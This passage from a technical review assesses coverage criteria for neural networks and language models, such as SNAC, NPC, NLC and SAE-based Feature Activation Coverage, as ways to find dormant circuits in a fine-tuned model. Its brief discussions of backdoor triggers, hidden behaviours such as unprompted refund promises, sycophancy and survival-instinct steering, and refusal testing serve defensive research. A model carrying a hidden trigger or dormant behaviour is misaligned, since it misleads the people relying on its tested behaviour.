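| Negative | 13 | 3 |

SNAC did best of the five neuron criteria they tested, and even SNAC reached a moderate correlation in only 5 of 29 combinations. In a smaller trial with 200 sets, sign-sign coverage had a correlation of −0.54. (Measures of how far an input's activations lie from those in training did better on some networks, and a later section covers them.)

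Chen and colleagues made adversarial pictures for one driving network by blocking out parts of the camera image. On the same test sets, the correlation was −0.99 for KMNC and 0.81 for SNAC. A partly blocked picture probably contains less for neurons to respond to, so the set visits fewer sections within their normal ranges and KMNC falls, while the unfamiliar patches push some neurons beyond those ranges and SNAC rises. Neither effect depends on whether the network steers correctly.

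The method of attack also matters. In ResNet-20, SNAC had a correlation of 0.72 with adversarial examples made by the fast gradient sign method, which alters an image in one step. The correlation was only 0.06 to 0.14 for three more refined methods, which Chen and colleagues describe as keeping the alteration small. They suggest that the one-step method produces images further from natural ones. SNAC therefore seems to measure how unfamiliar an input is, and unfamiliar inputs only sometimes cause errors.

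Chen and colleagues also tried test sets made only of natural inputs. Across seven measures, none of the 61 correlations with the share of errors reached moderate strength, and 45 were not significant. They attributed this to the small number of natural errors. That cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the networks misclassified about a third of their photographs. But random sets of 1,000 photographs from the same source are fairly similar to each other, so this was a weak test of coverage.

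In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) found that test-generation methods guided by coverage uncovered fewer defects than methods that follow the gradient towards an error, and did less to make a network robust through retraining. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, adding a larger model and higher-resolution images, and confirmed the result. However, they also found that retraining a network on errors from the gradient methods did not repair the errors that the coverage methods had found. The coverage methods may therefore find fewer errors but different ones.

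This evidence seriously weakens the case for using neuron coverage as a score. It is weaker evidence against using coverage to list inactive neurons, because a low correlation between the coverage percentage and the error rate does not show what an inactive neuron would do if something activated it. Coverage was also useful for listing unexecuted code in ordinary programs, even though the score was a weak measure there too.

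A list of unrun code is useful because a faulty line does no harm until it runs. A list of inactive neurons lacks this guarantee, because an error can arise from an unusual combination of neurons, each of which the fine-tuning data activated many times. A short list would therefore not show that the model was safe, and the neurons on a long list may not be the ones that cause errors.

### Errors compared with harmless changes

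Making all test sets the same size removes only part of the problem. An adversarial text differs from an ordinary one in that somebody has altered it and the model gets it wrong. Either difference could raise coverage. Ren and colleagues used three sets of texts to separate the two.

The original set held 5,000 test texts that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each category. The noise set held a copy of each text with changes to letters or words that did not change the model's answer. The adversarial set held a copy of each with changes that made the answer wrong. The adversarial copies came from three standard attacks, one that changes letters, one that changes words and one that does both.

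Ren and colleagues give an example from a task in which the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" left the answer correct, so that copy counted as noise, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made the answer wrong, so that copy counted as adversarial. They then measured how much coverage rose when they added either the noise set or the adversarial set to the original texts. Each combined set had 10,000 texts, 5,000 of them altered.

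The table shows the rise in percentage points for three of the criteria. Decoder models such as Llama-2 generate text, encoder models such as BERT only read it, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 have one part for reading and another for generating.

| Criterion | Decoder: noise | Decoder: errors | Encoder: noise | Encoder: errors | Encoder-decoder: noise | Encoder-decoder: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
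| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| SNAC | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |

The problem is clearest with SNAC. Adding errors raised it by 20 points or more, but adding harmless misspellings raised it nearly as much. DeepGauge's experiments, in which adversarial examples increased coverage, did not include a comparison with harmless changes.

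The extra coverage of 0.32% mentioned in the previous section comes from Ren and colleagues' abstract. Their results section gives 0.28%, which follows from the totals reported there. Summed over 33 combinations of criterion and model type, coverage rose by 2.849 with errors and 2.757 with noise. The rounded entries in their table give a smaller difference, about 0.23 percentage points per combination. On any of these figures, harmless changes account for at least about 95% of the rise.

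The difference is small but probably not due to chance. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five subsamples, and errors raised coverage significantly more than noise in 16 of the 26 combinations they could test. They could not test another seven because coverage had no room to rise, so the average includes criteria that could not have shown a difference. The clearest exception to the small difference is the decoder models at a threshold of 0.75, where errors raised coverage about twice as much as noise. But the gap there was still only 2.2 points, too small to infer from a coverage figure that a test set contains errors.

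Supporters of neuron coverage can answer that adversarial errors are the wrong errors to look for. An attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model fail, so the altered text stays close to the original and activates mostly the same neurons. A misspelling like "Medicwne" probably doesn't activate a part of the model that fine-tuning never exercised. The company is worried about a different kind of failure, such as a circuit that fine-tuning left unchanged and that makes the model start promising refunds in a new setting. A coverage measure could miss misspellings and still detect that kind of failure.

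This is a fair answer on behalf of the list. The experiments say little about dormant behaviour, because none of the errors in them came from it. But the answer comes at a cost, since DeepXplore, DeepGauge and sign-sign coverage all drew much of their original support from disagreements or adversarial examples. If such errors are the wrong target, that support goes too, and supporters need new evidence that coverage finds the right kind of fault. (A later section considers attacks on under-covered neurons.)

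Ren and colleagues did find some benefit when they used coverage to guide a search. They generated 10,000 new texts from 1,000 originals by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. When a new text raised coverage without causing an error, the program kept it for further changes.

| Guidance | Errors among 10,000 generated texts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| NC | 1,604 |
| NBC | 1,815 |
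| SNAC | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

NC alone added only 15 errors, which could easily be chance. All three criteria together raised the share of errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, a difference of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more errors. The abstract gives the percentage-point difference as a 4.56% increase, and the introduction gives 3.35%, which does not match the results. For translation and summarisation, Ren and colleagues measured the output's overlap with a reference text, which fell by 7.11% with unguided changes and by 10.65% with guided changes.

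Part of the gain may have come from how the search works. The unguided method seems to have altered only the original texts, while the guided one also altered texts it had already changed, and accumulated changes are more likely to confuse a model. Still, the result agrees with the small jailbreak trial by Zhou and colleagues and with experience with testing ordinary programs. Coverage is more useful for choosing the next test than for grading a finished set.

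### Coverage and diversity

The supporters' best reply is that coverage tracks the diversity of a data set even if it does not track errors. Ren and colleagues tested this with the set of near-copies mentioned earlier. They took a small part of the 5,000 original texts and filled the set back up to 5,000 with slightly altered versions. They also made a larger set in the same way. A good measure of diversity should rank the original texts as most diverse, followed by the larger set of near-copies and then the smaller one.

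Coverage produced this order in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion. In Llama-2, for example, SNAC was 45.1% for the original texts, 36.4% for the larger set of copies and 26.5% for the smaller one. Ordinary texts scored higher than a larger number of near-copies, so coverage did not depend only on the number of inputs. Three of the seven failures involved NC at low thresholds and were due at least partly to saturation. Another three involved NLC and NLC+, two measures of how the neurons in a layer vary together. (NLC+ also depends on the order of the inputs, which the next section discusses.) On translation and summarisation, coverage produced the same order in 18 of 22 combinations.

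The missing-category test from the previous section gave the right result in 30 of 33 cases. Together, these results are good evidence that coverage responds to variety if the threshold is high enough to avoid saturation.

The practical value of this is less certain. Ren and colleagues built sets with obvious gaps. Comparing the texts would have exposed the near-copies, and counting labels would have exposed the missing category. Coverage would be worth measuring if it revealed gaps that such simple checks miss, but they did not compare it with any of these checks.

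However, the test with missing categories is the study's most encouraging evidence for the list. The list depends on some neurons staying inactive when a kind of text is left out, and in this test some did. In BERT, the difference was about 15% of all neurons at a threshold of 0.75.

Ren and colleagues did not look at which neurons these were. The neurons may have belonged to circuits that handle the missing category, or they may have been general-purpose neurons that needed slightly more varied text to pass the threshold. The study used fine-tuned models, so it is closer to the email sorter than the work on image networks is. But it measured the coverage of test texts and did not examine what the uncovered neurons could do.

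### Raising coverage on purpose

If high coverage made a test set better, then raising it should help. Harel-Canada and colleagues tried this directly. They took two standard attacks, which alter an image until the network gets it wrong, and added a term that spreads activity more evenly over the neurons. For one of the attacks, the search looks for the alteration δ that minimises

c·L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ Σ D(aₗ, U)

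Here x is the original image, and L falls as the network moves away from the correct answer. The term ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel. In the last term, aₗ stands for the activations in layer l, U for a pattern in which all neurons are equally active, and D for the difference between the two. The constant c weights the attack, and λ weights the new term.

They varied λ from 0 to 100,000 and produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, for six image classifiers and two networks that steer cars. The added term usually raised coverage, though for one of the steering networks it lowered average coverage at the two higher thresholds. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each of three qualities, and counted a correlation of 0.7 or more as strong.

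| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong correlations with errors came from the same digit network under the same attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues used two automatic scores from image-generation research to judge how natural the images looked. One measures how far a set of images is from the originals in the internal features of another network. The researchers left digits out of this assessment because the scores suit photographs.

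The last row concerns output bias. Each suite began with equal numbers of images from every class, and Pielou's evenness measures how varied the network's answers were after the images were altered. It is 1 when the answers are spread equally over all classes and, with ten classes, 0.3 when they are split evenly between two. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for higher coverage tends to produce images that the network assigns to those classes.

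These results are good evidence against using coverage as a target, but they do not show that coverage itself makes errors harder to find. The search had to balance several aims, so giving more weight to one left less for the others. The average attack succeeded on 65% of images with λ at 0, 53% with λ at 1 and 35% with λ at 100,000, but any additional aim might have had a similar effect. The added term also pulls all the neurons in a layer towards the same level of activity, which a photograph of an unusual scene would be unlikely to do. A tester who raised coverage by collecting rare but real photographs might get quite different results. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their finding as a lack of correlation and say that they do not consider neuron coverage useless.

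The objection does not affect a list made from existing data, because nobody has to invent emails to see which neurons the company's real ones leave inactive. It would matter at the next step, when somebody wants to know what a neuron on the list does. A program could construct a text that activates the neuron strongly, but the text might be gibberish that no customer would send. It would be safer to start by reading the real texts in the broad sample that activate the neuron most.

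## The case for counting paths and layer patterns

Two neurons can both count as covered even if no picture has activated them together, as in the example of the imaginary clown with the red nose. Several research groups have concluded that a coverage tool should count combinations of neurons rather than individual neurons.

Sekhon argues for this because a neuron's value depends on which neurons in the previous layer are active together. Failures in ordinary software also support the idea, since nearly all of them seem to come from interactions between only a few settings. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) go further and treat a whole layer as the smallest unit worth measuring. They point out that even a neuron below the threshold can affect the network's answer.

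### Too many combinations

A group of n neurons that are each either on or off has 2ⁿ possible patterns, so 20 neurons have 1,048,576. Even if 10,000 emails all produced different patterns, more than 99% of the patterns would remain uncovered. Coverage therefore stays near zero whatever the data, which is the opposite of saturation, and the list of uncovered patterns is too long for anyone to read.

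DeepGauge included a criterion of this type, which records the k most active neurons in each layer. Yuan and colleagues tried it with k = 10 on ResNet50, an image network trained on 50,000 small photographs. They recorded the patterns from the training images and then added 10,000 ordinary test images. Every test image produced a new pattern, but so did every one of 10,000 noisy copies of only 100 images, so the criterion was only measuring the number of inputs. The result also depends heavily on k. With k = 50, the ordinary test images produced only 1,034 new patterns.

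The usual remedy is to check small groups of neurons. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, introduced a tool called DeepCT that does this within each layer. (Lei Ma also led the work on DeepGauge.) They give an example with four neurons and four inputs, where 1 means on and 0 means off:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
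| Input 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The inputs produce only 4 of the 16 full patterns, but they produce 20 of the 24 on/off combinations (83%) across the six pairs of neurons. The four missing combinations, in which either neurons 1 and 3 differ or neurons 2 and 4 differ, make a list short enough for a tester to work with.

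However, coverage saturates again when the groups are small. Suppose each of 20 neurons is on for half of all inputs, independently of the others. After 10,000 inputs, the share of a group's on/off patterns that have not appeared is about (1 − 1/2ᵗ)^10,000, where t is the number of neurons in the group.

| Neurons in each group | Patterns per group | Uncovered after 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | practically 0% |
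| 10 | 1,024 | 0.006% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 9% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 54% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 86% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 99% |

Coverage is informative only in a narrow range of group sizes, and that range moves with the size of the data set.

Another difficulty is that real neurons are not independent. Sekhon counted triplets of two neurons in one layer and one in the next, and required every on/off combination of each pair within a triplet. Across three digit networks, 550 generated images covered 98.5% of neurons but only 31% of these combinations. In LeNet-1 the figure was 11.6%, because most images switched on every neuron. Many of its gaps probably involve neurons that are almost never off. A missing combination may mean that the data lack something or that the network can hardly produce that combination, and the coverage figure is the same either way.

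The amount of computation is a problem too, as it was for sign-sign coverage. Ren and colleagues considered only criteria whose computation grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of neurons (such as its square), which excludes full patterns.

There is little evidence that pair coverage helps to find errors. When Ma and colleagues used DeepCT to guide a search on two digit-recognition networks, almost 10% of the generated tests were adversarial examples, compared with none of the random ones. But they had first discarded the 266 of 1,000 starting images on which random changes had already caused errors, so random testing was bound to do badly on the rest.

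### Neuron Path Coverage

Combinations that run through several layers are even more numerous. In a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, there are 100¹⁰ ways to choose one neuron from each layer. DeepPath, an early path criterion described in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), treats the network as a graph of neurons joined by weighted connections. In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) object that nobody knows what such a path means. Their method, Neuron Path Coverage (NPC), keeps only the neurons that contributed to an answer the network gave.

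NPC finds them with an existing technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. Suppose a network classifies a picture as a dog with a score of 10. The technique divides those 10 points among the neurons in the last hidden layer according to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, and continues back to the pixels. These shares, known as relevance, add up to 10 in every layer. A neuron that counted against "dog" gets a negative share.

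NPC then selects neurons in each layer, from most to least relevant, until their total relevance exceeds a fraction α of the score. For example, if the score is 10 and a layer's five neurons have relevance 5, 3, 2.5, 1 and −1.5, then with α = 0.7 the total must exceed 7, so NPC selects the first two. With α = 0.9 the total must exceed 9, so it selects the first three. The neurons selected in all the layers make up the picture's "critical decision path".

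A training set produces too many paths to compare one by one, so Xie and colleagues sort each class's paths into a few clusters according to the neurons they contain. The paths for white dogs and brown dogs, for example, might end up in different clusters. They then merge each cluster into one path, keeping only the neurons that appear in more than a chosen share of the cluster's paths.

To measure coverage, NPC compares each test input's path with every merged path for the class that the network chose. It does this one layer at a time, dividing the number of neurons the two paths share by the number that appear in either. If the input's path contains neurons A, B and C in some layer and the merged path contains B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4. Xie and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into 200 equal bands, and an input covers the band that its similarity falls in. Structural NPC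 is the share of all bands, over every class, cluster and layer, that the test set covers. (A second version uses the distance between the input's activations and those of the most similar training example.)

NPC therefore measures which degrees of similarity to a path the tests have covered. An uncovered band of similarity might mean that no picture classified as a dog had a path in layer 5 that overlapped by about 20% with the path for white dogs. A tester would find it hard to know what to do about that gap. The merged paths are easier to interpret than the score.

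### What the paths contain

Xie and colleagues used five image classifiers to test whether the paths matter. For each training image, they set the neurons on its path to zero and recorded whether the network's answer changed. They then did the same with all the neurons off the path. The table gives the results at the values of α they chose.

| Images and network | Neurons on the path | Answers changed by disabling the path | Answers changed by disabling the rest |
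|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, SADL-1 | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| Small photographs, SADL-2 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Small photographs, VGG16 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| House numbers, AlexNet | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, VGG16 | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

This result follows partly from how NPC builds the paths. A path contains neurons that supported the answer and leaves out those that opposed it, so disabling everything outside the path also disables the opposing neurons. Even so, it is impressive that the first VGG16 network gave the same answer on 99.9% of images with more than four-fifths of its neurons disabled.

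The clusters also seem to correspond to real differences, at least for digits. Images in the same cluster had an average path similarity of 0.71. Images of the same digit in different clusters averaged 0.38, about the same as images of different digits (0.39). On the ImageNet classes, clustering made almost no difference.

The experiments on coverage itself are less convincing. Xie and colleagues replaced 1% to 10% of 1,000 correctly classified images with misclassified ones, and NPC rose more steadily than the other criteria. But they rescaled each criterion's changes by its own range, so their graphs do not show whether the rises were large enough to be useful. They also found that, in test sets of 500 images, structural NPC had an average correlation of 0.87 with the spread of the network's answers over the classes. The definition makes some correlation almost inevitable, because an input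 can cover bands only for the class that the network assigns it to. A test set with answers in only a few classes therefore cannot cover the bands for the others.

Like a circuit, a decision path is a selection of neurons from several layers, and researchers can test either one by disabling the selected neurons or all the others. But a path belongs to one input and one answer, whereas a circuit performs an identifiable computation on many inputs. Researchers can extract a path without knowing what it computes. A path can also be far larger than a circuit. The paths in the table contain 13% to 41% of each network's neurons, while Arora and colleagues needed only about a hundred neurons to control subject–verb agreement in a language model. Finally, a path lists the neurons in each layer but not the connections between them, so it doesn't show which neuron influenced which.

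Causal coverage is meant to supply those connections. Zhenlan Ji's 2025 thesis, *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems*, models a network as a graph of causes and effects and measures how many of the inferred relations between neurons a test set exercises. This addresses the weakness of sign-sign coverage, in which two neurons could switch together without one affecting the other. In *DL_CC*, the code published with the method, Ji reports better results than earlier criteria on natural images, adversarial examples and backdoor inputs. A backdoor input contains a hidden trigger that someone has trained the network to misbehave on. The company with the email sorter fears something closer to a backdoor than to misspellings or altered pixels. But a tester who has backdoor inputs already knows the trigger, so detecting them is easier than finding an unknown behaviour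 from a list of unexercised relations.

### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues abandoned discrete items and set eight requirements for a coverage criterion. It should use neurons' exact outputs rather than on/off states, reflect correlations between neurons, describe how a layer's outputs are distributed, and respond to how densely they cluster. It should also be able to use training data, run as fast matrix arithmetic, add new inputs without starting again, and need no settings such as a threshold. They judged that none of 12 existing criteria met all eight.

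Their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), is based on covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. For neurons i and j with activations a and b,

cov(i, j) = average of (a − mean of a) × (b − mean of b)

The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. NLC adds up the absolute values for all pairs in a layer, divides by the square of the number of neurons m, and sums over the layers:

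NLC = Σₗ (1/mₗ²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

Suppose a layer has two neurons and two inputs produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both variances are 1 and the covariance is 1, so the layer's NLC score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. Adding two inputs that produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1) would complete the four on/off combinations and raise pair coverage from 50% to 100%. But the covariance would fall to 0, and the score would fall to (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. NLC can therefore fall when the data first exercise two neurons separately, even though the reformers originally complained about untested combinations.

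NLC nonetheless did well in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. They compared 10,000 real photographs with two sets of noisy copies of 100 photographs, one of 10,000 copies and one of 100,000. In ResNet50, the real photographs raised NLC by 1.03 over its level for the training data, while the smaller set of copies raised it by 0.05 and the larger by 0.47. KMNC with ten sections rose by 8.9 percentage points for the real photographs and by about 40 for either set of copies. NLC also worked well as a guide for generating test images. ResNet50 misclassified 8,716 of 10,000 altered images from a search guided by NLC, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 randomly altered ones, and the guided images scored as more natural on two automatic measures.

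### Monotonicity, order and diversity

Kim and colleagues accept the search experiment but argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion. Their first objection is that NLC is not monotonic, meaning that adding a test can lower the score, as +5 and −5 did in the earlier example of a neuron's variance. Criteria that count covered items avoid this, because an item stays covered once an input has covered it.

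Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem, and their program updates the score only when a new input increases it. The score therefore depends on the order of the inputs. If +10 and −10 come first, the variance is 100, and the score stays there because adding +5 and −5 would lower it. If +5 and −5 come first, the variance is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

Kim and colleagues shuffled each test set 20 times to see how much input order affected the score. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was up to 4.22% of the highest score on small photographs and up to 10.42% on ImageNet. Ren and colleagues found that NLC+, a version of the measure they tried on language models, also depended on input order. Engineers routinely shuffle fine-tuning data, so a company could get a different score for the same emails each time.

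NLC also has no upper bound, so a score of 400 doesn't show how much is left to test, whereas 80% branch coverage shows that a fifth of the branches remain. Yuan and colleagues deliberately set no maximum and advise developers to make the score as high as they can. Kim and colleagues reply that developers then can't know when to stop.

A single total also hides differences. Kim and colleagues give two covariance matrices for three neurons. In the first, neuron 2 varies with both of the others, and in the second, only neurons 1 and 3 vary together. The absolute values of the entries add up to 16 in both matrices. In every network they measured, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the score. They recommend reporting each layer separately.

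Kim and colleagues also suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the matrix, which measures the volume that the activations spread over. This corrects the two-neuron example above, where the determinant is 0 for the first two inputs and 1 for all four. They acknowledge that the determinant takes more computation and leaves the other problems unsolved. It also has a drawback for finding unused neurons, because if a single neuron in a layer never varies, the determinant is zero whatever the other neurons do.

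The two groups disagree most about what coverage should measure. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a more diverse test set must have higher coverage, and they judged criteria by whether they ranked real photographs above noisy copies. Kim and colleagues answer that diversity depends on how one measures it. They compared average histograms of neuron activations and found that noisy copies of 100 random photographs stayed very close to the full test set. Copies of 100 photographs from a single cluster differed from the full set about 200 times as much.

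That is a fair warning against treating one ranking as the truth. But an average histogram is a poor way to detect rare behaviour, because a neuron that responds to one photograph in a thousand barely changes it. Yuan and colleagues assume that 100 photographs contain less than 10,000 do, which seems more sensible for finding untouched circuits.

Kim and colleagues also question whether coverage should track the ability to reveal faults. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that images altered without changing the network's answer should score lower than ordinary test images. Kim and colleagues found that such images killed 46 of 101 mutants, while ordinary ones killed 44. A difference of two mutants provides a counterexample but is too small to establish a general rule. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, still lists the link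 between structural coverage and the goals of testing among the field's unsolved problems.

### Locating what is missing

Even a perfect diversity score would not show the company where to look. NLC condenses the covariances of every layer into one number, which doesn't identify any neuron, circuit or kind of text. The covariance matrix contains more information, but its rows of zeros only identify neurons that never varied. A zero covariance between two neurons that do vary is not necessarily a gap, because they may have varied independently.

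Paths are more promising. The company could extract them from a broad sample of text, cluster them, and find the clusters that no email resembled. Each of these clusters would come with a list of neurons and the texts that produced it, so someone could read the texts and discover, for example, that they were all translation requests.

Counting paths might also work better for the circuit that produces refund promises. Neuron coverage counts the whole circuit as covered because angry emails activate it. But if the neurons that lead to the promise contribute nothing to the name of a department, they have no relevance to the sorter's answers and are not on its paths. A path criterion could then list them as unused even though they were active.

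Xie and colleagues tested NPC only on image classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of classes. A language model writes a reply by choosing one token after another from a large vocabulary, so the company would have to decide which of those choices to trace. The company could also find only the paths that the broad sample produced. If nothing in the sample made the model promise a refund, the company would have no refund path to check the emails against.

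## The case for counting concepts

One neuron may respond to both French text and football results. If the company's emails mention football but contain no French, neuron coverage counts that neuron as covered, and the list of inactive neurons doesn't show that French is missing. A model may also represent French by a pattern across many neurons, each of which also responds to other things. Ordinary English emails could then cover every neuron in the pattern without producing the pattern.

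Supporters of concept coverage therefore count the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of neurons. An SAE must reconstruct the model's activations from only a few features at a time, so they hope each feature will represent a single concept. In one SAE for a language model, feature 2039 responds to questions about whom to rob, feature 17612 to requests for help with cheating in exams, and feature 46477 to the word "According". If the data never activate feature 17612, a tester can see what kind of example is missing, which is seldom possible with a neuron.

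### Feature Activation Coverage

Those three features come from *Less is Enough*, which introduces Feature Activation Coverage (FAC), the method closest to what the company needs. FAC compares a fine-tuning set with a broader collection of text, the anchor set, and lists the features that only the anchor set activates.

The researchers trained an SAE with 65,536 features on about 711,000 user queries. It reads the activations at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, halfway through the model. At each token, it scores every feature and keeps the 20 highest. For each text, the researchers recorded a feature's highest activation on any token, because averaging would dilute a feature that responds to a single word. The feature counts as active if this value exceeds a threshold, which is 0 by default.

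They then keep only the features relevant to the task. GPT-4o mini reads the ten passages that activate each feature most, summarises what they have in common and rates the feature's relevance as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". They discard the features rated "No". Two people checked samples of the features that GPT-4o mini had selected, and both judged 84% to 86% of them relevant.

FAC is the number of task-relevant features that the fine-tuning data activate, divided by the number that the anchor data activate. Suppose there are six task-relevant features:

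| Feature | Active in the anchor data | Active in the fine-tuning data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| 3 | Yes | No | Missing |
| 4 | Yes | No | Missing |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| 6 | No | No | Not reported |

FAC is 3/5, and the missing features are 3 and 4. The fine-tuning data lack feature 6 as well, but FAC cannot report it because the anchor data never activate it. (If the fine-tuning data did activate feature 6, the formula as printed would give 4/5, although features 3 and 4 would still be missing. The list is safer to use than the fraction.)

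Like neuron coverage, FAC depends on a threshold. One data set the researchers generated for detecting toxic queries had a FAC of 81.8% at a threshold of 0, 45.8% at 1 and 40.7% at 2.

### Filling the gaps

The researchers used the list to generate new training examples. For each missing feature, a language model writes a few texts from the feature's description. The program then gives the model one text that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and prompts it to write more like the strong one. It keeps only new texts that activate the feature in the SAE. For toxicity detection, the anchor set of 8,637 examples revealed 214 missing features, and the program kept 200 new texts.

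Data sets with higher FAC produced better toxicity detectors, with a correlation of 0.95. This correlation is weak evidence by itself because the data sets may differ in many ways besides coverage, so the researchers also varied coverage directly by filling 30%, 60% or 100% of the missing features. The table compares the results with those of the best rival method for generating the same amount of data. Scores are percentages, except for the steering scores, which are differences between two percentages.

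| Task | Correlation with FAC | 30% filled | 60% filled | 100% filled | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic queries | 0.95 | 45.6 | 46.6 | 49.1 | 45.4 |
| Predicting which reply people prefer | 0.85 | 68.6 | 71.6 | 74.8 | 71.9 |
| Steering sycophancy | 0.88 | 6.0 | 18.7 | 40.7 | 21.3 |
| Steering survival instinct | 0.79 | 21.3 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 23.3 |
| Following instructions | 0.72 | 10.2 | 18.1 | 21.3 | 11.1 |

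The toxicity score summarises how well a detector finds toxic queries without raising false alarms, and random guessing would score about 7%. The steering scores measure how far researchers can push a model towards or away from a behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. The last row shows the share of replies that a judge model preferred to those of GPT-4-Turbo.

Filling more features improved results on every task, but it usually also means adding more examples. For toxicity detection, the researchers ruled out the extra examples as the explanation by repeating the experiment with 200 examples each time. They also tried filling 90% of the features, and the score rose at every step in both versions. The steering results are much less reliable because they rest on five missing features for sycophancy and seven for survival instinct, and the sycophancy score with 30% of the features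 filled had a standard deviation of 28 points.

Another experiment compared missing features with random ones. In this one, the researchers also adjusted the model's inner layers, whereas the toxicity row in the table comes from training only the final classifier. The detector reached 62.6% with examples written for missing features and 50.6% with examples written for randomly chosen SAE features. Relevance to toxicity alone might explain this gap, because the random choice apparently included unrelated features, such as the one for "According". A fairer test of whether missing features are the ones to fill would compare them with toxicity features that the data already covered.

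The method did little for mathematics and programming. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three models improved by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, one model did not improve and the other two gained 0.8 and 1.5 points. The models had solved at most 12% of the programming problems beforehand, so they had much room to improve. *Less is Enough* suggests that reasoning depends on circuits across several layers, which features from one layer may not capture.

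### Missing examples or hidden behaviours

These experiments show that FAC can find useful training examples that a data set lacks. A toxicity detector that has seen questions about theft but none about cheating in exams will probably improve when someone adds questions about cheating. It can improve this way even if it has no hidden behaviour. The researchers did not test for hidden behaviour, which would have required activating the missing features in the fine-tuned model and checking whether it did anything unexpected.

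The email company would also have to change the method. FAC discards features that are irrelevant to the task, but the company is looking for features unrelated to sorting emails. GPT-4o mini would presumably rate a feature for refund promises "No", and the filter would remove it. The company could skip the filter, or keep the features that would matter if the model ever acted on them.

The anchor set would need replies as well as incoming emails, because a feature that responds to promises of money may become active only while the model is writing one. If the anchor set included customer-service conversations with such promises, the feature could appear on the list, since the replies in the fine-tuning data are only department names. The feature for threats to sue would not appear, because angry emails in the fine-tuning data activate it. FAC would then identify the unwanted output but miss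 the circuit that triggers it.

Without the relevance filter, the list could be very long. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to look for gaps in test sets, not in fine-tuning data. They ran ten benchmarks through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and nine missed at least 30% of the SAE's features, which would be almost 20,000 features in an SAE as large as FAC's. They then used another language model to pick out the missing concepts that seemed to belong in each benchmark.

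Some of the gaps they found look real. The ten benchmarks together missed 314 features, including ones labeled "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". In a separate analysis of SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering, compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts. This fits the benchmark's contents, since none of its twelve software projects is a compiler or a security tool.

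Bohacek and colleagues also measured how well the model performed on each concept by averaging its scores on the test questions, giving more weight to questions that activate the concept more strongly. If a concept has an activation of 3 on a question the model gets right and 1 on a question it gets wrong, its performance score is 3/4. This keeps a concept's activity separate from the model's graded behaviour. They acknowledge that a low score need not mean the model is bad at the concept, because the concept may simply occur in difficult questions. A later section considers whether training changed the circuit behind an active feature.

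### Choosing the concepts in advance

A tester who already knows which dangers to look for can avoid SAEs. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose such a method in *RACC* for testing whether a language model refuses harmful requests. They argue that most of what neurons encode is irrelevant to safety, so they measure coverage along a few directions derived from harmful prompts.

They start with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts and record the model's activations in its middle layers. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on up to 64 directions. For a new prompt x with activations h(x), the activation of component j is

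fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where vⱼ is the component's direction and μ is the average for the calibration set. RACC combines six criteria based on these values.

| Criterion | What counts as covered |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | A component whose activation exceeds 5 on at least one prompt |
| Top-k feature coverage | A component that is among the two strongest on at least one prompt |
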